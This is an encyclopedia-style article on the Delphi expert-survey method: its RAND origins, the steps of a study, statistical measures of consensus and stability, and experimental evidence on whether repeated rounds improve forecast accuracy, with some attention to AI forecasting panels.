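# Delphi forecasts of AI development, competition between states, and misinformation

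## How a Delphi study works

A Delphi study is a survey that asks a panel of experts the same questions at least twice. The experts answer anonymously. Between rounds, the research team running the study, known as the facilitator, sends every panel member a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and each member may then keep or change their earlier answer. The result is usually a median answer with some measure of the spread around it. Planners took up the method in the 1960s to forecast when new technologies would arrive, and medicine has used it most since the 1980s. More recently, researchers have used it to forecast when artificial intelligence will gain particular abilities, whether rivalry between states and between firms will lead them to neglect safety, and how far false information will spread.

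### Origins at RAND

The method comes from the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that did much of its early work for the US Air Force. RAND had been looking for better ways to pool expert opinion since the late 1940s. *The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) dates the key addition to 1953, when Dalkey and his colleague Olaf Helmer, a mathematician, began to question the same experts repeatedly and show them summaries of the group's answers between rounds.

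The first Delphi study had a secret subject. Seven experts, four of them economists, had to think like a Soviet planner, pick the best industrial targets in the United States, and estimate how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American munitions output by a set amount. Their first answers ranged from 50 bombs to 5,000, according to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*. After five questionnaires, about a week apart, the largest answer was only about three times the smallest, according to *Delphi Process* (Brown, 1968). The final range that heise online gives, 167 to 360, is narrower. Brown also mentions that the experts' target lists had little in common beyond the steel industry. A report that gave only the number of bombs would have hidden this disagreement.

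Dalkey and Helmer's *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (1963) described the experiment publicly about ten years after it took place. Most readers outside defence learned of the method a year later, from Gordon and Helmer's *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964). For that study, Helmer and Theodore Gordon, a RAND consultant, asked six panels about the next fifty years, a period that has now ended.

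In *Delphi*, Dalkey (1967) identifies three faults in ordinary meetings. First, the person who talks most tends to sway the group, though psychologists had found no significant link between influence over a group and knowledge of the subject. Second, much of the talk is irrelevant or repeated. Third, the group presses its members to compromise. Anonymity addresses the first fault, since nobody knows which answer came from the loud or senior member. Controlled feedback addresses the second by letting members communicate only through the facilitator's summaries. To address the third, the group's answer is a statistic, normally the median, so nobody has to give way for the group to have a result. Dalkey expected opinions still to differ at the end of the last round, so the common view of Delphi as a method for producing consensus is slightly inaccurate, though RAND's own descriptions encouraged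 it.

### The steps of a study

A study starts with facilitators choosing the experts, normally by hand rather than by random sampling. *RAND Methodological Guidance for Conducting and Critically Appraising Delphi Panels* (Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues, 2023), RAND's current manual, advises recruiting people with different backgrounds and views, and notes that results are sensitive to who is on the panel. Helmer distrusted "extreme specialists" and preferred people who could see a wider picture. For the 1964 study, Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people and got answers from 82, of whom 42 were RAND staff or consultants. When half the panel comes from one organisation, the panel may share that organisation's assumptions, and no later step in the procedure removes them.

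The result can also depend on who drops out. Khodyakov and colleagues note that it is not rare for half the panel or more to leave before the end. According to Linstone and Turoff's early handbook, *The Delphi Method* (1975), dropout can spoil a study when the facilitator ignores a disagreement and the discouraged dissenters stop answering, because the remaining answers then look like consensus.

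In the classical design, the first round is open. The 1964 science panel was asked to list inventions and breakthroughs its members thought were both urgently needed and feasible within fifty years, and the facilitators reduced the replies to 49 items. Many later facilitators skip this round and write the statements themselves from the published literature. This saves time, but the panel then rates only the futures the facilitators thought of.

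A good deal can go wrong when facilitators turn loose answers into statements. One of the 49 items began as the popular use of "personality control drugs", and the median expert expected it by 2050. Gordon and Helmer suspected that panel members understood the question in different ways, so they rewrote it to cover widespread, socially accepted use of non-narcotic drugs for specific psychological effects. The median fell to 2000. They then excluded alcohol, and it fell to 1983. They could not tell how much of this the wording caused, since the panel had also received feedback in the meantime and some of its members had changed. The automation panel had similar trouble with machine intelligence. An early version of the question was about machines becoming the most significant intelligence on earth, and a later one was about a machine that comprehends standard IQ tests and scores above 150.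 Even then, the middle half of the answers ran from 1985 to 2025. The facilitators added that "comprehends" meant only the ability to respond to printed questions, and in the next round the middle half ran from 1984 to 2000.

The experts then rate each item. A forecasting panel may name a year or give the probability that something happens by a fixed date. Gordon and Helmer asked each expert to divide the probability among successive periods, then calculated the year by which the expert thought the event had a 50% chance of having happened. Health studies more often use a scale of five to nine points. The scale and the consensus criterion, which is the study's rule for declaring agreement, can both affect whether a panel appears to agree. Facilitators also decide which items to drop. Of the 49 items, Gordon and Helmer judged that 10 already showed a reasonable consensus, picked 17 of the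 other 39 for further questioning, and dropped the remaining 22.

The fullest form of controlled feedback takes four rounds. Brown illustrates it with a question about world population in 2000. In the first round, the experts give a number. In the second, they see the median and the interquartile range, which holds the middle half of the answers, and give their reasons. In the third, they read each other's reasons and are invited to argue against them. In the fourth, they read the counter-arguments and give a final figure.

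Many studies send panel members the numbers without the rationales, the written reasons behind them. Members who see only a median don't learn why others disagree with them, so they have little to go on except the majority's view. In an experiment reported in *The Delphi Method, IV* (Dalkey, Brown and Cochran, 1970), adding one relevant fact to the median and quartiles led people to change more of their answers and made the answers more accurate. RAND's usual practice also gave experts a reason to move toward the median, because facilitators asked only those far from it to justify their answers. Gordon and Helmer later admitted that they should have pressed harder for the minority's reasons and given the panel a chance to criticise them.

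Published studies have two to seven rounds, usually two or three. More rounds tire participants, and Khodyakov and colleagues warn of "forced consensus", in which a dissenter gives in just to be finished. They want the facilitator to set in advance either the number of rounds or a stopping rule, such as ending the study when answers no longer change. Otherwise, the facilitator can stop at whichever round looks best. A usable report gives the final medians, the spread, the number of people who answered each round, and the reasons of those who continued to disagree with the majority.

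### An invented example

Suppose a facilitator asks seven experts by what year an AI system will have run a profitable company for twelve months without a human making any of the company's decisions.

| Expert | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2028 | 2029 |
| B | 2029 | 2030 |
| C | 2030 | 2031 |
| D | 2032 | 2033 |
| E | 2035 | 2035 |
| F | 2041 | 2038 |
| G | 2060 | 2060 |

The median of the first round is the fourth of the seven answers, 2032. With so few answers, one common convention takes the second-lowest and second-highest as the quartiles, so the middle half runs from 2029 to 2041, a width of twelve years. The facilitator sends back these figures with the rationales of A and G, whose answers lie outside that range. A writes that software can already do the ordering, advertising and accounts, and lacks only reliability over many months. G writes that company law requires human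 directors and that legislatures are slow.

A, B, C and D had not thought about the law, and each adds a year to their forecast. F finds the point about reliability persuasive and moves to a date three years earlier. E and G do not change their forecasts. The median is now 2033, and the middle half of the forecasts spans eight years, from 2030 to 2038, instead of twelve.

Suppose G loses patience and skips the second round. The other six answers have a median of 2032 and a middle half from 2030 to 2035. The spread has shrunk from eight years to five, although nobody has changed their mind. G's disagreement is really about the law rather than AI. A facilitator who looked only at the numbers would see an outlier and miss this, but reading G's rationale would lead them to split the question into what the system can do and what the law allows. The example also shows why Delphi researchers prefer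 the median to the mean. If G had written 2160 in the first round, the median would still be 2032, but the mean would jump from 2036 to 2051.

### Variants and neighbouring methods

The study described so far is a forecasting Delphi, in which panelists predict what will happen, or when. In a Policy Delphi, panelists consider what ought to be done, and the aim is to map their disagreement. The facilitator recruits up to about fifty people with opposed and even extreme views, and has them rate each policy option for desirability, feasibility and importance. A wide spread in the final ratings, which would be a disappointment in a forecasting Delphi, may be the main finding of a Policy Delphi.

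A real-time Delphi has no rounds. Experts log in to a website, see the group's current answer and the comments beside it, and revise their own answers as often as they like until the facilitator closes the site. Linstone and Turoff used the name in 1975 for studies in which a computer compiled the answers. Khodyakov and colleagues report that the results resemble those of conventional studies and that fewer people may drop out. However, experts see different feedback depending on when they log in, and the first see almost none. Medical researchers have added the "modified Delphi", in which experts often meet face to face between two rounds of rating and so give up the anonymity that Dalkey thought essential.

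A one-round survey gives participants no feedback, so they don't have to respond to objections. However, it can reach thousands of people and, with proper sampling, represent a whole profession, which a Delphi panel cannot do. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as the group's estimate of its probability. Traders have money at stake but don't have to explain their reasoning. A forecasting tournament collects probabilities from many people and scores them once the outcomes are known. Organisers use these scores to identify superforecasters, people with a proven record of unusual accuracy. Markets and tournaments both need questions that can be settled within a reasonable time. A Delphi study doesn't, which makes it more flexible but also makes its forecasts much harder to prove wrong.

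Horizon, resolution and calibration are useful terms for comparing these methods. The horizon is the time between a forecast and the date it is about. In the 1964 study, disagreement grew roughly in proportion to the horizon. When the median date was *x* years ahead, the middle half of the answers ranged on average from about two-thirds of *x* to five-thirds of *x* years ahead. For a median of 2000, then 36 years away, that meant roughly 1988 to 2024. Resolution is the settling of a question as true or false, or by a measured value. A forecast such as "AI will transform work" can never be resolved, though the IQ question above is nearly resolvable. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70 per cent chance, about 70 per cent of them occur. Judging calibration takes dozens of resolved questions, and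 a panel that gives only median dates has stated very few probabilities to check.

### Why AI attracts the method

Dalkey divided the information that reaches decision-makers into knowledge, opinion and speculation. By opinion he meant claims that have some basis but too little confirmation to count as knowledge. Delphi is meant for opinion, and much of what governments would like to know about the next decade of AI falls into that category. Data are scarce because the events have not happened and have few precedents. The field also changes so fast that last year's evidence is already out of date. No settled theory connects what we can measure today, such as computing power or test scores, to what societies and governments will do with AI systems. Khodyakov and colleagues recommend Delphi for questions about the future on which expert opinion is the only evidence, and advise against it where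 the evidence is already strong.

Panelists' opinions can shift between rounds because of the news as well as the feedback, so Gordon and Helmer thought their gap of about two months between rounds was too long. Their panel on war prevention gave lower probabilities of a major war in January 1964 than in June 1963, and they suspected that events in those seven months were the cause. A major AI release between two rounds could affect a panel in the same way today, and the final table would not show it. They also warned that a Delphi study cannot uncover unexpected breakthroughs and can only narrow down the dates of developments that people already anticipate.

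RAND also published harsher criticism. In *Delphi Assessment*, Sackman (1974) called the conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated. Experiments are needed to test whether repeated rounds improve forecasts, but one limit follows from logic alone. Dalkey pointed out that a group holds at least as much misinformation as any one of its members. If the experts on an AI panel have all made the same mistake, further rounds will only draw their answers closer together around it.

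## How agreement in a panel is measured

A Delphi study need not end in consensus, but *Consensus measurement in Delphi studies* (von der Gracht, 2012) treats measuring it as an important part of the analysis. The paper reviews the measures researchers have used since the 1960s. Researchers who declare consensus have chosen a statistic and a cut-off, and the same answers can count as consensus under one choice but not another.

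### Measures for ratings

Suppose twenty experts rate a statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Three choose 3, ten choose 4 and seven choose 5. In the formulas below, m is the number of experts and xᵢ is expert i's rating.

The most common measure is the share of answers that fall in a chosen band:

P = 100 × (number of ratings in the band) / m

If the band is 4 and 5, P is 17/20, or 85 per cent. Many studies would call this high consensus. *Governing rapid technological change*, a study of European AI policy by Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), uses that label for anything above 80 per cent. The twenty ratings also just reach the 85 per cent cut-off in *Assessing Intellectual Disability in Culturally and Linguistically Diverse Adults*, a British Delphi study with a small panel, which describes that cut-off as stringent.

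A cut-off for consensus means little unless the reader knows which band of ratings counts as agreement. Experts answering at random would put about 40 per cent of their ratings at 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, whereas they would put a third at 7 to 9 on a nine-point scale. *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus* (Schifano and Niederberger, 2025) describes an experiment by Lange and colleagues with three-, five- and nine-point scales. With a cut-off of 75 per cent, the five-point scale produced the least consensus and the nine-point scale the most, but the bands also contained different numbers of points, so scale length alone may not explain the difference.

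Another approach starts from the median, M, and takes each expert's distance from it:

dᵢ = |xᵢ − M|

A study can report the experts' average distance from the median or the share of experts within some distance of it. Here the median is 4, the average distance is 0.5, and all twenty experts are within one point. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) counts a panel as agreeing only if at least 90 per cent of ratings are within one point of the median and more than 60 per cent are exactly on it. The twenty ratings meet the first condition but fail the second, because only half of them are on the median. Without the second condition, a panel spread evenly over 2, 3 and 4 would count as agreeing, even though those ratings cover three-fifths of the scale.

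Saeri and colleagues state this rule inconsistently, however. Their supplement sets the second condition at more than 50 per cent, and their chart captions mention only the first condition. The twenty ratings still fail the supplement's rule, since exactly half is not more than half, but they pass the rule in the captions. If one expert had chosen 4 instead of 5, the ratings would also pass the supplement's rule but still fail the one in the main text.

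The interquartile range is the distance between the quartiles:

IQR = Q₃ − Q₁

Q₁ is the median of the lower half of the sorted answers and Q₃ the median of the upper half, though other conventions can give slightly different values. Here Q₁ is 4 and Q₃ is 5, so the interquartile range is 1, which counts as consensus on a five-point scale in many studies. The outer quarters of the panel have no effect on this range, which is a weakness. If sixteen experts chose 5 and four chose 1, the interquartile range would be 0, although a fifth of the panel chose the opposite extreme. In a simulation of panels of 6 to 50 people, which science.gov lists under *Sample records for delphi consensus study*, panel size affected the interquartile range more than it affected any of the eight other indices.

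Some health researchers set a limit on opposition as well as a minimum level of support, so that majority support does not hide a sizeable minority who disagree. In *Developing a Core Outcome Set for Assessing Clinical Safety Outcomes*, a protocol for a study of prostate cancer trials, an outcome normally qualifies if at least 70 per cent of participants rate it 7 to 9 and fewer than 15 per cent rate it 1 to 3. Under that rule, an outcome that a fifth of the panel rated 1 to 3 would fail even if everyone else rated it 7 to 9.

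The coefficient of variation compares the standard deviation, s, with the mean, x̄:

x̄ = Σxᵢ / m

s = √( Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² / (m − 1) )

CV = s / x̄

For the twenty ratings, the mean is 4.2, the standard deviation 0.70 and the coefficient of variation 0.17. The coefficient works well for quantities with a true zero, such as costs, but a rating scale has no true zero. If the facilitator had numbered the scale the other way round, with 1 for "strongly agree", the mean would be 1.8 and the coefficient 0.39, even though every expert's opinion was the same. Calendar years make the coefficient misleadingly small. A standard deviation of ten years around 2040 gives a coefficient of about 0.005, which looks like near-perfect agreement, so a facilitator using it for dates should count years from the present.

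Experts asked for a date may also answer "never". The facilitator cannot include that answer in a mean, but can include it in a median by ranking it after every date. The upper quartile is still a date as long as fewer than a quarter of the panel answer "never".

### A split panel

Now suppose a second panel of twenty gives nine 1s, one 2, one 4 and nine 5s.

| Measure | First panel | Split panel |
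|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| Median | 4 | 3 |
| Share choosing 4 or 5 | 85% | 50% |
| Share within one point of the median | 100% | 10% |
| Share on the median | 50% | 0% |
| Average distance from the median | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| Interquartile range | 1 | 4 |
| Coefficient of variation | 0.17 | 0.66 |

The mean and median of the split panel are both 3, a rating nobody gave. Eighteen of the twenty members chose a rating at one end of the scale or the other, but a reader who saw only the mean and median would think the experts were neutral. All the measures of spread show the split, and a simple bar chart of the answers would show it faster.

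Schifano and Niederberger found that 21 per cent of 287 health studies used a mean or median in their definition of consensus. A mean or median shows where a panel's answers are centred, but not how close together they are. For example, if eleven panellists answer 5 and nine answer 1, the median is 5 even though the panel is divided.

### Rankings

When experts put items in order instead of rating them, the standard measure is Kendall's W, also called the coefficient of concordance. Suppose m experts each rank n items from 1 to n, without ties. Add up the ranks that each item receives, and call the total for item i Rᵢ. The average of these totals is always m(n + 1)/2. S is the sum of their squared distances from that average:

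S = Σ(Rᵢ − m(n + 1)/2)²

If all the experts give the same ranking, S takes its largest possible value, m²(n³ − n)/12. W is S as a fraction of that maximum:

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

Kendall's W runs from 0, for no agreement, to 1, for identical rankings. Suppose three experts rank four risks, A to D. One ranks them 1, 2, 3, 4, another 1, 3, 2, 4, and the last 2, 1, 3, 4. The rank totals for the four risks are 4, 6, 8 and 12, and their average is 7.5. S, the sum of the squared differences from that average, is 35, so W is 12 × 35 / (9 × 60), or about 0.78. That is fairly strong agreement, mostly because all three experts ranked D last.

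A low W is harder to interpret, because a value near 0 can come from experts who rank at random or from two equal camps with exactly opposite rankings, which give every item the same total. Statistical significance doesn't help much either, since the usual test only checks whether the rankings could be random. With 100 experts and ten items, a W of 0.05 would be highly significant despite showing almost no agreement.

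### Stability between rounds

All of these measures describe a single round. Stability, which is separate from agreement, is how little the answers change between rounds. If the split panel gave the same ratings again, its answers would be perfectly stable even though its members still disagreed completely. Another round would probably achieve nothing, and the facilitator could reasonably stop and report two camps.

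A panel can also reach agreement in one round and lose it in the next. *An exploration of the use of simple statistics to measure consensus* reports an item on which 55 per cent of the panel chose "agree" in the first round, 100 per cent in the second and 67 per cent in the third. The percentages suggest a panel of only about a dozen, so a few people could cause large swings. A larger panel produced a similar reversal during the development of *ACCORD (ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document)*, a 2024 guideline on how to report consensus studies in biomedicine. Its developers accepted an item only if it had at least 80 per cent agreement over two rounds. Support for an item about involving patients and the public went from 87.5 per cent to 73.1 and then 76.0, so it would have passed only under a one-round rule. The comments suggested that panelists thought such involvement essential in some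 studies but not in others, and disliked some of the wording. The steering committee later restored the item by its own unanimous vote, although the panel had not reached the required agreement.

One simple measure of stability compares how many experts chose each answer in two successive rounds:

D = 100 × Σ|aₖ − bₖ| / 2m

Here aₖ and bₖ are the numbers of experts who chose answer k in the earlier and the later round, and m is the same in both. The 2 is there because each expert who changes answer lowers one count and raises another. Linstone and Turoff's handbook includes a proposal to treat answers as stable when they change by less than 15 per cent. If two of the three experts who chose 3 in the first panel moved to 4, D would be 10 per cent.

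D would be 0 if the two camps in the split panel changed places, even though every expert had reversed their opinion. The share of experts who kept their earlier answer is therefore also worth reporting.

Either figure requires the same people to answer the same question twice, but many studies are not set up that way. Facilitators often remove items that have reached consensus to keep the questionnaire short. Niederberger, Schifano and colleagues did this in the Delphi study behind their reporting guideline, DELPHISTAR (*Delphi studies in social and health sciences*, 2024), so nobody knows whether agreement on those items would have lasted. Ojanen and colleagues asked new questions in their second round, and only 12 of the 19 respondents had taken part in the first.

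Feedback about consensus may change the answers. *Consensus in the Delphi method* (2021) draws on five three-round studies in which 628 mental health experts judged whether various categories were relevant. Barrios Cerrejón and colleagues found that opinion moved further towards the group when feedback showed that at least 75 per cent of the panel considered a category relevant, and tended to move away when the figure was lower. Categories with strong support may be easier to agree on, so feedback may not explain the whole difference. Still, the finding is a reason to be careful about treating last-round answers as independent judgments.

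### When dissenters leave

In the previous section's invented example, the spread of forecasts narrowed when one expert skipped a round. Percentage agreement can also rise when experts leave. Suppose fourteen of twenty experts agree with a statement, which is 70 per cent. If four of the other six then leave, fourteen of sixteen agree, or 87.5 per cent. That is enough for most consensus criteria, even though no one has changed their mind.

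Among the studies in Schifano and Niederberger's review whose panels did not grow, the last round had on average 19 per cent fewer experts than the first. It is less clear how often those who leave are dissenters. *Using the Delphi Technique to Determine Which Outcomes to Measure*, a systematic review, warns that people with minority opinions may be more likely to drop out, and *The Same Instrument, Differently Tuned*, an article from July 2026, adds that authors seldom report such changes openly. Others may leave because they are busy. Schifano and Niederberger found that most studies gave no reasons for dropout.

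A facilitator can check whether dropout has raised the level of agreement by comparing the first-round answers of people who left with those of people who stayed. In the example, 14 of the 16 who stayed had agreed from the start, so the whole rise comes from dropout. A stricter check counts everyone who left as still disagreeing, which brings the figure back to 70 per cent. Facilitators can also invite the whole original panel to every round, including people who missed one. The protocol for *Development of a checklist of standard items for processing individual participant data* includes this step to reduce false consensus. In an experiment by Boel and colleagues that Schifano and Niederberger cite, the response rate was 61 per cent with this approach and 46 per cent when only people who had answered the previous round were invited.

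### Probability distributions

Saeri and colleagues asked each expert to judge the severity of AI risks by dividing 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They thought that asking for a single level would have hidden how uncertain each expert was. They set no consensus criterion for these answers because, in their view, the usual thresholds do not suit distributions.

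The difficulty is that an average distribution mixes uncertainty with disagreement. Imagine a panel in which every expert gives 50 points to negligible harm and 50 to catastrophic harm. In another panel, half the experts give all 100 points to negligible harm and the other half give all 100 to catastrophic harm. The average is the same in both cases, but the first panel agrees entirely and the second could hardly disagree more. If we number the levels from 1 to 5, we can separate the two by splitting the variance, V, of the average distribution:

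V = (1/m) Σσᵢ² + (1/m) Σ(μᵢ − μ̄)²

μᵢ and σᵢ² are the mean and variance of expert i's own distribution, and μ̄ is the average of those means. The first term is the experts' own uncertainty and the second is the disagreement between their means. V is 4 for both panels. In the first panel all of it comes from the first term, and in the second panel all of it comes from the second.

Comparing experts' mean ratings can miss a disagreement, because an expert who is sure of level 3 has the same mean as one who is evenly torn between 1 and 5. Looking at each level separately is safer, for instance by reporting the interquartile range of the probabilities that experts give to catastrophic harm. For rare events, the ratio between estimates matters as well as the difference. Estimates of 1 and 10 per cent are nine points apart, as are 50 and 59, but in the first case one expert thinks the event ten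 times as likely as the other does. A confidence interval around the panel's average is no substitute for these comparisons, because it narrows as the panel grows, even if the experts remain as far apart as before.

### What studies report, and what they should

Many Delphi studies have not defined the consensus they claim to measure. *Defining consensus* (Diamond, Grant and colleagues, 2014) examined a random sample of 100 Delphi studies published between 2000 and 2009. About 98 set out to assess consensus, but only 72 gave a definition. Schifano and Niederberger's review of health studies from 2018 to 2021 cannot show whether practice has improved, because it included only studies with a definition. The reviewers excluded 194 of 490 candidates because the definition was unclear or because they could not tell whether the study was a Delphi.

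Of the remaining 287, 81 per cent used percentage agreement, usually with a cut-off of 70, 75 or 80 per cent, though cut-offs ranged from 40 to 100. A fifth used a measure of spread such as the interquartile range, and only 2 per cent used Kendall's W or something similar. Just 9 per cent stopped when answers became stable. Perhaps most worrying, 61 per cent did not report when they had chosen their definition of agreement. Someone who chooses it after seeing the answers can easily pick one that the panel meets.

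Reporting guidelines are meant to close these gaps. Under *CREDES Criteria*, an earlier guideline, reports should explain how the panel reached consensus and how the facilitators handled items without it. Under ACCORD, authors should state their definition of consensus, give their reasons for it, and report whether items that had met it went to a further vote. DELPHISTAR covers more types of Delphi study, including those that do not seek consensus. It adds the reason for stopping, the treatment of dissent, and the number of experts invited and taking part in each round.

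DELPHISTAR does not include an item on how a study handled refusals and dropouts. Niederberger and colleagues accepted an item if at least 75 per cent of their panel rated it 6 or 7 on a seven-point scale. By the last round the panel had shrunk from 91 people to 56, so an item needed 42 such ratings. The item on refusals and dropouts got 41, one too few. An item recommending an illustration of the process, such as a flow chart, got 42 and was included.

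## Whether repeated rounds make forecasts more accurate

When a panel's answers converge over several rounds, they may be moving toward the truth or only toward the panel's own median. Researchers can tell which only by asking questions whose answers they can check, as they have in experiments since the 1960s. On average, feedback makes the group's answer slightly more accurate, but accuracy improves much less than agreement does, and some panels have become less accurate from one round to the next.

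### Dalkey's experiments at RAND

In the spring and summer of 1968, Dalkey and his colleagues paid students, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles, to estimate almanac figures, such as the number of telephones in use in Africa in 1965. The students didn't know the answers but knew enough to make a reasoned guess, so Dalkey thought the task was a fair substitute for expert opinion. A typical session had twenty questions. First-round answers to the same question often differed by a factor of ten thousand. Between rounds, the students saw the median and quartiles of the group's answers.

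Dalkey compared first-round and second-round medians in 220 cases. The median became more accurate in 89, less accurate in 51 and stayed the same in 80. No group of the eleven had more medians get worse than get better, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the medians improved far less than the spread narrowed, and when a group's first median was already close to the truth, any change was likely to make it less accurate.

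The students might have improved just by thinking again. To check this, Dalkey had two groups answer a second time without seeing anyone else's answers. In one group the median answer improved on nine questions and got worse on nine, and in the other it improved on four and got worse on seven. In a comparison group that received feedback, it improved on eight and got worse on five. Dalkey concluded that feedback caused the improvement, but these are small differences on twenty questions, and some later experiments found the opposite.

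He also compared Delphi with discussion. Ten graduate students, in two groups of five, answered half of a set of twenty questions in meetings and the other half through four rounds of questionnaires. The questionnaires gave the more accurate answer 13 times and the meetings 7 times. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in four. In another experiment, 23 people answered alone, saw the group's figures and answered again, then discussed the questions in groups of two or three. The feedback improved the median answer to eight questions and worsened it for four, while the discussion improved it for nine and worsened it for eight.

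A 1966 dissertation by Campbell, which Dalkey cites in support, found a more lopsided result. Graduate students forecast sixteen economic indicators over a short period, some using Delphi and others using any method they chose. The Delphi forecasts were more accurate for thirteen indicators, and the other forecasts were more accurate for two.

### Why agreement alone does not help

A simple identity explains how a panel can come to agree without becoming more accurate. Let T be the true value, xᵢ the answer of expert i, m the number of experts and x̄ the mean of their answers. Then:

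(x̄ − T)² = (1/m) Σ(xᵢ − T)² − (1/m) Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

The squared error of the group's mean, x̄, equals the average of the experts' squared errors minus the variance of their answers. This follows from writing each expert's error, xᵢ − T, as (xᵢ − x̄) + (x̄ − T), then squaring and averaging over the panel. The cross term vanishes because deviations from a mean add up to zero.

Repeated rounds can bring experts closer together without making their average forecast more accurate. Suppose the true value is 50 and four experts answer 20, 40, 60 and 100. Their mean is 55, so the group's squared error is 25, which equals the experts' average squared error (900) minus the variance of their answers (875). Now suppose feedback moves the answers to 50, 52, 58 and 60. The experts become much more accurate individually, with an average squared error of 42, but the variance also falls, to 17. The mean is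 still 55 and the group's squared error is still 25. The median gets worse, moving from 50, which was exactly right, to 55. Someone who saw only the last round would see close agreement and might trust the forecast far more than the first-round answers justified.

Revision helps when the less accurate experts move more than the accurate ones. For example, if four experts forecast 20, 40, 60 and 100 and the true value is 50, their mean is 55 and its squared error is 25. If only the expert who said 100 revises, down to 84, the mean falls to 51 and the squared error to 1, although the forecasts remain far apart. But if that expert instead persuades those at 40 and 60 to move up to 60 and 80, the mean rises to 65 and the squared error to 225. The variance is 875 both before and after this change, so the facilitator could not tell from the spread that the mean had become less accurate.

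In the RAND experiments, the changes people made between rounds mostly improved the group's accuracy. Dalkey called the people who kept their first answers "holdouts" and those who changed them "swingers". The holdouts tended to be more accurate at first, so when the swingers moved toward the group, the group's average moved toward the holdouts and usually toward the truth. This explains only part of the gain. Among people equally far from the median, those further from the truth also changed their answers more, as if they had some knowledge they hadn't used in the first round. However, the median influenced the changes much more than the truth did.

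Later work supports the basic account. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, describe their own 1996 experiment, in which the panelists who were more accurate at the start changed their answers less. The evidence that confidence identifies these panelists is poor. A 1975 study found that confident panelists changed less, but Rowe and Wright found no such link. In the RAND experiments, students who rated themselves as knowledgeable were no more accurate than the whole group. If panelists keep their answers out of stubbornness, feedback will pull the rest of the panel toward those answers.

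Convergence also makes a narrow interquartile range weaker evidence of accuracy in the last round of a study than in the first. In the first round of Dalkey's experiments, the average error grew in proportion to the standard deviation of the answers, so a wide spread was a good reason to distrust the median. In the second round, the error for a given spread was larger, and Dalkey concluded that "too much convergence" had taken place.

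### Comparisons with averaging and with meetings

Facilitators who want only a group estimate could stop after one round and average the answers, which takes far less work. The best-known summary of whether further rounds are worth the extra work is Rowe and Wright's *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999). In their count, Delphi outperformed simple averaging in twelve studies, did worse in two, and tied in two. It outperformed ordinary meetings in five studies, did worse in one, and tied in two.

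According to Rowe and Wright's later account, only five of the twelve studies that favoured Delphi reported a significant rise in accuracy between rounds, and two of those five may report the same data. In five others, Delphi usually improved accuracy, or improved it by a margin that chance could explain. The last two found a benefit only under some conditions. In one, further rounds improved forecasts of when an event would happen but not of whether it would. The two studies that found Delphi made accuracy worse were fairly clear. Gustafson and colleagues found in 1973 that the final Delphi answers were worse than the first-round averages on seven of eight items, and Boje and Murnighan found in 1982 that panels got worse on three of four items. Counting the studies for and against Delphi also gives a small experiment with a tiny effect the same weight as a large one.

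Delphi's record against meetings depends partly on which studies count. In *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets*, Graefe and Armstrong (2010) excluded two papers that had not measured the accuracy of numerical estimates, which changed the count of studies in Delphi's favour from 5–1 to 3–1. They then ran an experiment with 227 students at the University of Pennsylvania, in 44 groups of mostly four to six people. Eleven groups held ordinary meetings; eleven were "nominal groups", whose members estimate alone, talk, and then estimate alone again; eleven used a two-round Delphi with comments; and eleven traded in a prediction market with play money. Every group answered the same ten questions about percentages, such as the share of Americans aged 65 or over in 2000, given that it had been 4.1 per cent in 1900.

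| Method | Average error, in percentage points | Questions significantly better than meetings | Questions significantly worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 5.62 | 2 | 0 |
| Nominal groups | 5.92 | 1 | 1 |
| Prediction markets | 7.07 | 0 | 3 |
| Meetings | 7.21 | – | – |

The overall differences between the four methods were not statistically significant, but only Delphi did significantly better than an average of the participants' own earlier estimates. The setting may have helped the meetings, because students who have just met have no boss to defer to. It probably hurt the markets, which had only a handful of traders, who could not explain their trades. The participants preferred talking to one another, but those who had met face to face had the least confidence in their group's answers, and the Delphi participants had the most.

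Little evidence supports running more than three rounds. Rowe and Wright cite one experiment in which estimates improved up to the fourth round and another in which accuracy peaked in the third and then declined.

### Feedback with and without reasons

If revision helps only when the right people change their minds, panelists need some way to judge who is right, which a good argument might provide but a median can't. In an early experiment, Dalkey had students outside the interquartile range write down their reasons and sent these to the rest of the group, but accuracy did not improve. In a previous session that also included reasons, the answers were best in the second round and got worse afterwards. He suspected that the benefit of sharing more opinions diminishes quickly and that hard facts might help more, as the later RAND experiment with one added fact suggested.

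Later experiments found more benefit in showing panelists reasons. Rowe and Wright report that in a 1974 study by Best, reasons together with averages could produce more accurate judgments than averages alone. In their own 1996 experiment, some panelists saw only the group's averages, some saw only reasons, and some answered again with no feedback. The panelists who saw reasons changed their forecasts least, but their changes tended to be in the right direction, and their accuracy improved most. The others made larger changes that did not tend to make their forecasts more accurate. The results may differ from Dalkey's because everyone in the reasons condition could contribute an argument, whereas Dalkey had asked only the outliers. People may also have less to say about telephones in Africa than about a question on which they have real evidence.

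Some experiments found averages useless as feedback. In studies by Boje and Murnighan and by Parenté and colleagues, groups that answered again without feedback did at least as well as Delphi groups. Rowe and Wright note that most experimenters had given their panels only means or medians. They recommend sending every panelist the average and everyone's reasons, though they call the advice to collect reasons from all panelists tentative. Boje and Murnighan's panels became less accurate even though they received some written arguments, so sharing reasons does not guarantee better forecasts.

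The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), developed by Mark Burgman and colleagues at the University of Melbourne, also lets the experts talk to each other. Experts first look into the question and answer privately. For a quantity, each gives the lowest and highest plausible values and a best estimate, then states how confident they are that the true value lies within that range. The facilitator shows the group all the answers without names and leads a discussion, in person or online, in which the experts compare evidence and clear up ambiguous wording. They don't have to agree. Each then gives a second private estimate, and the facilitator averages these.

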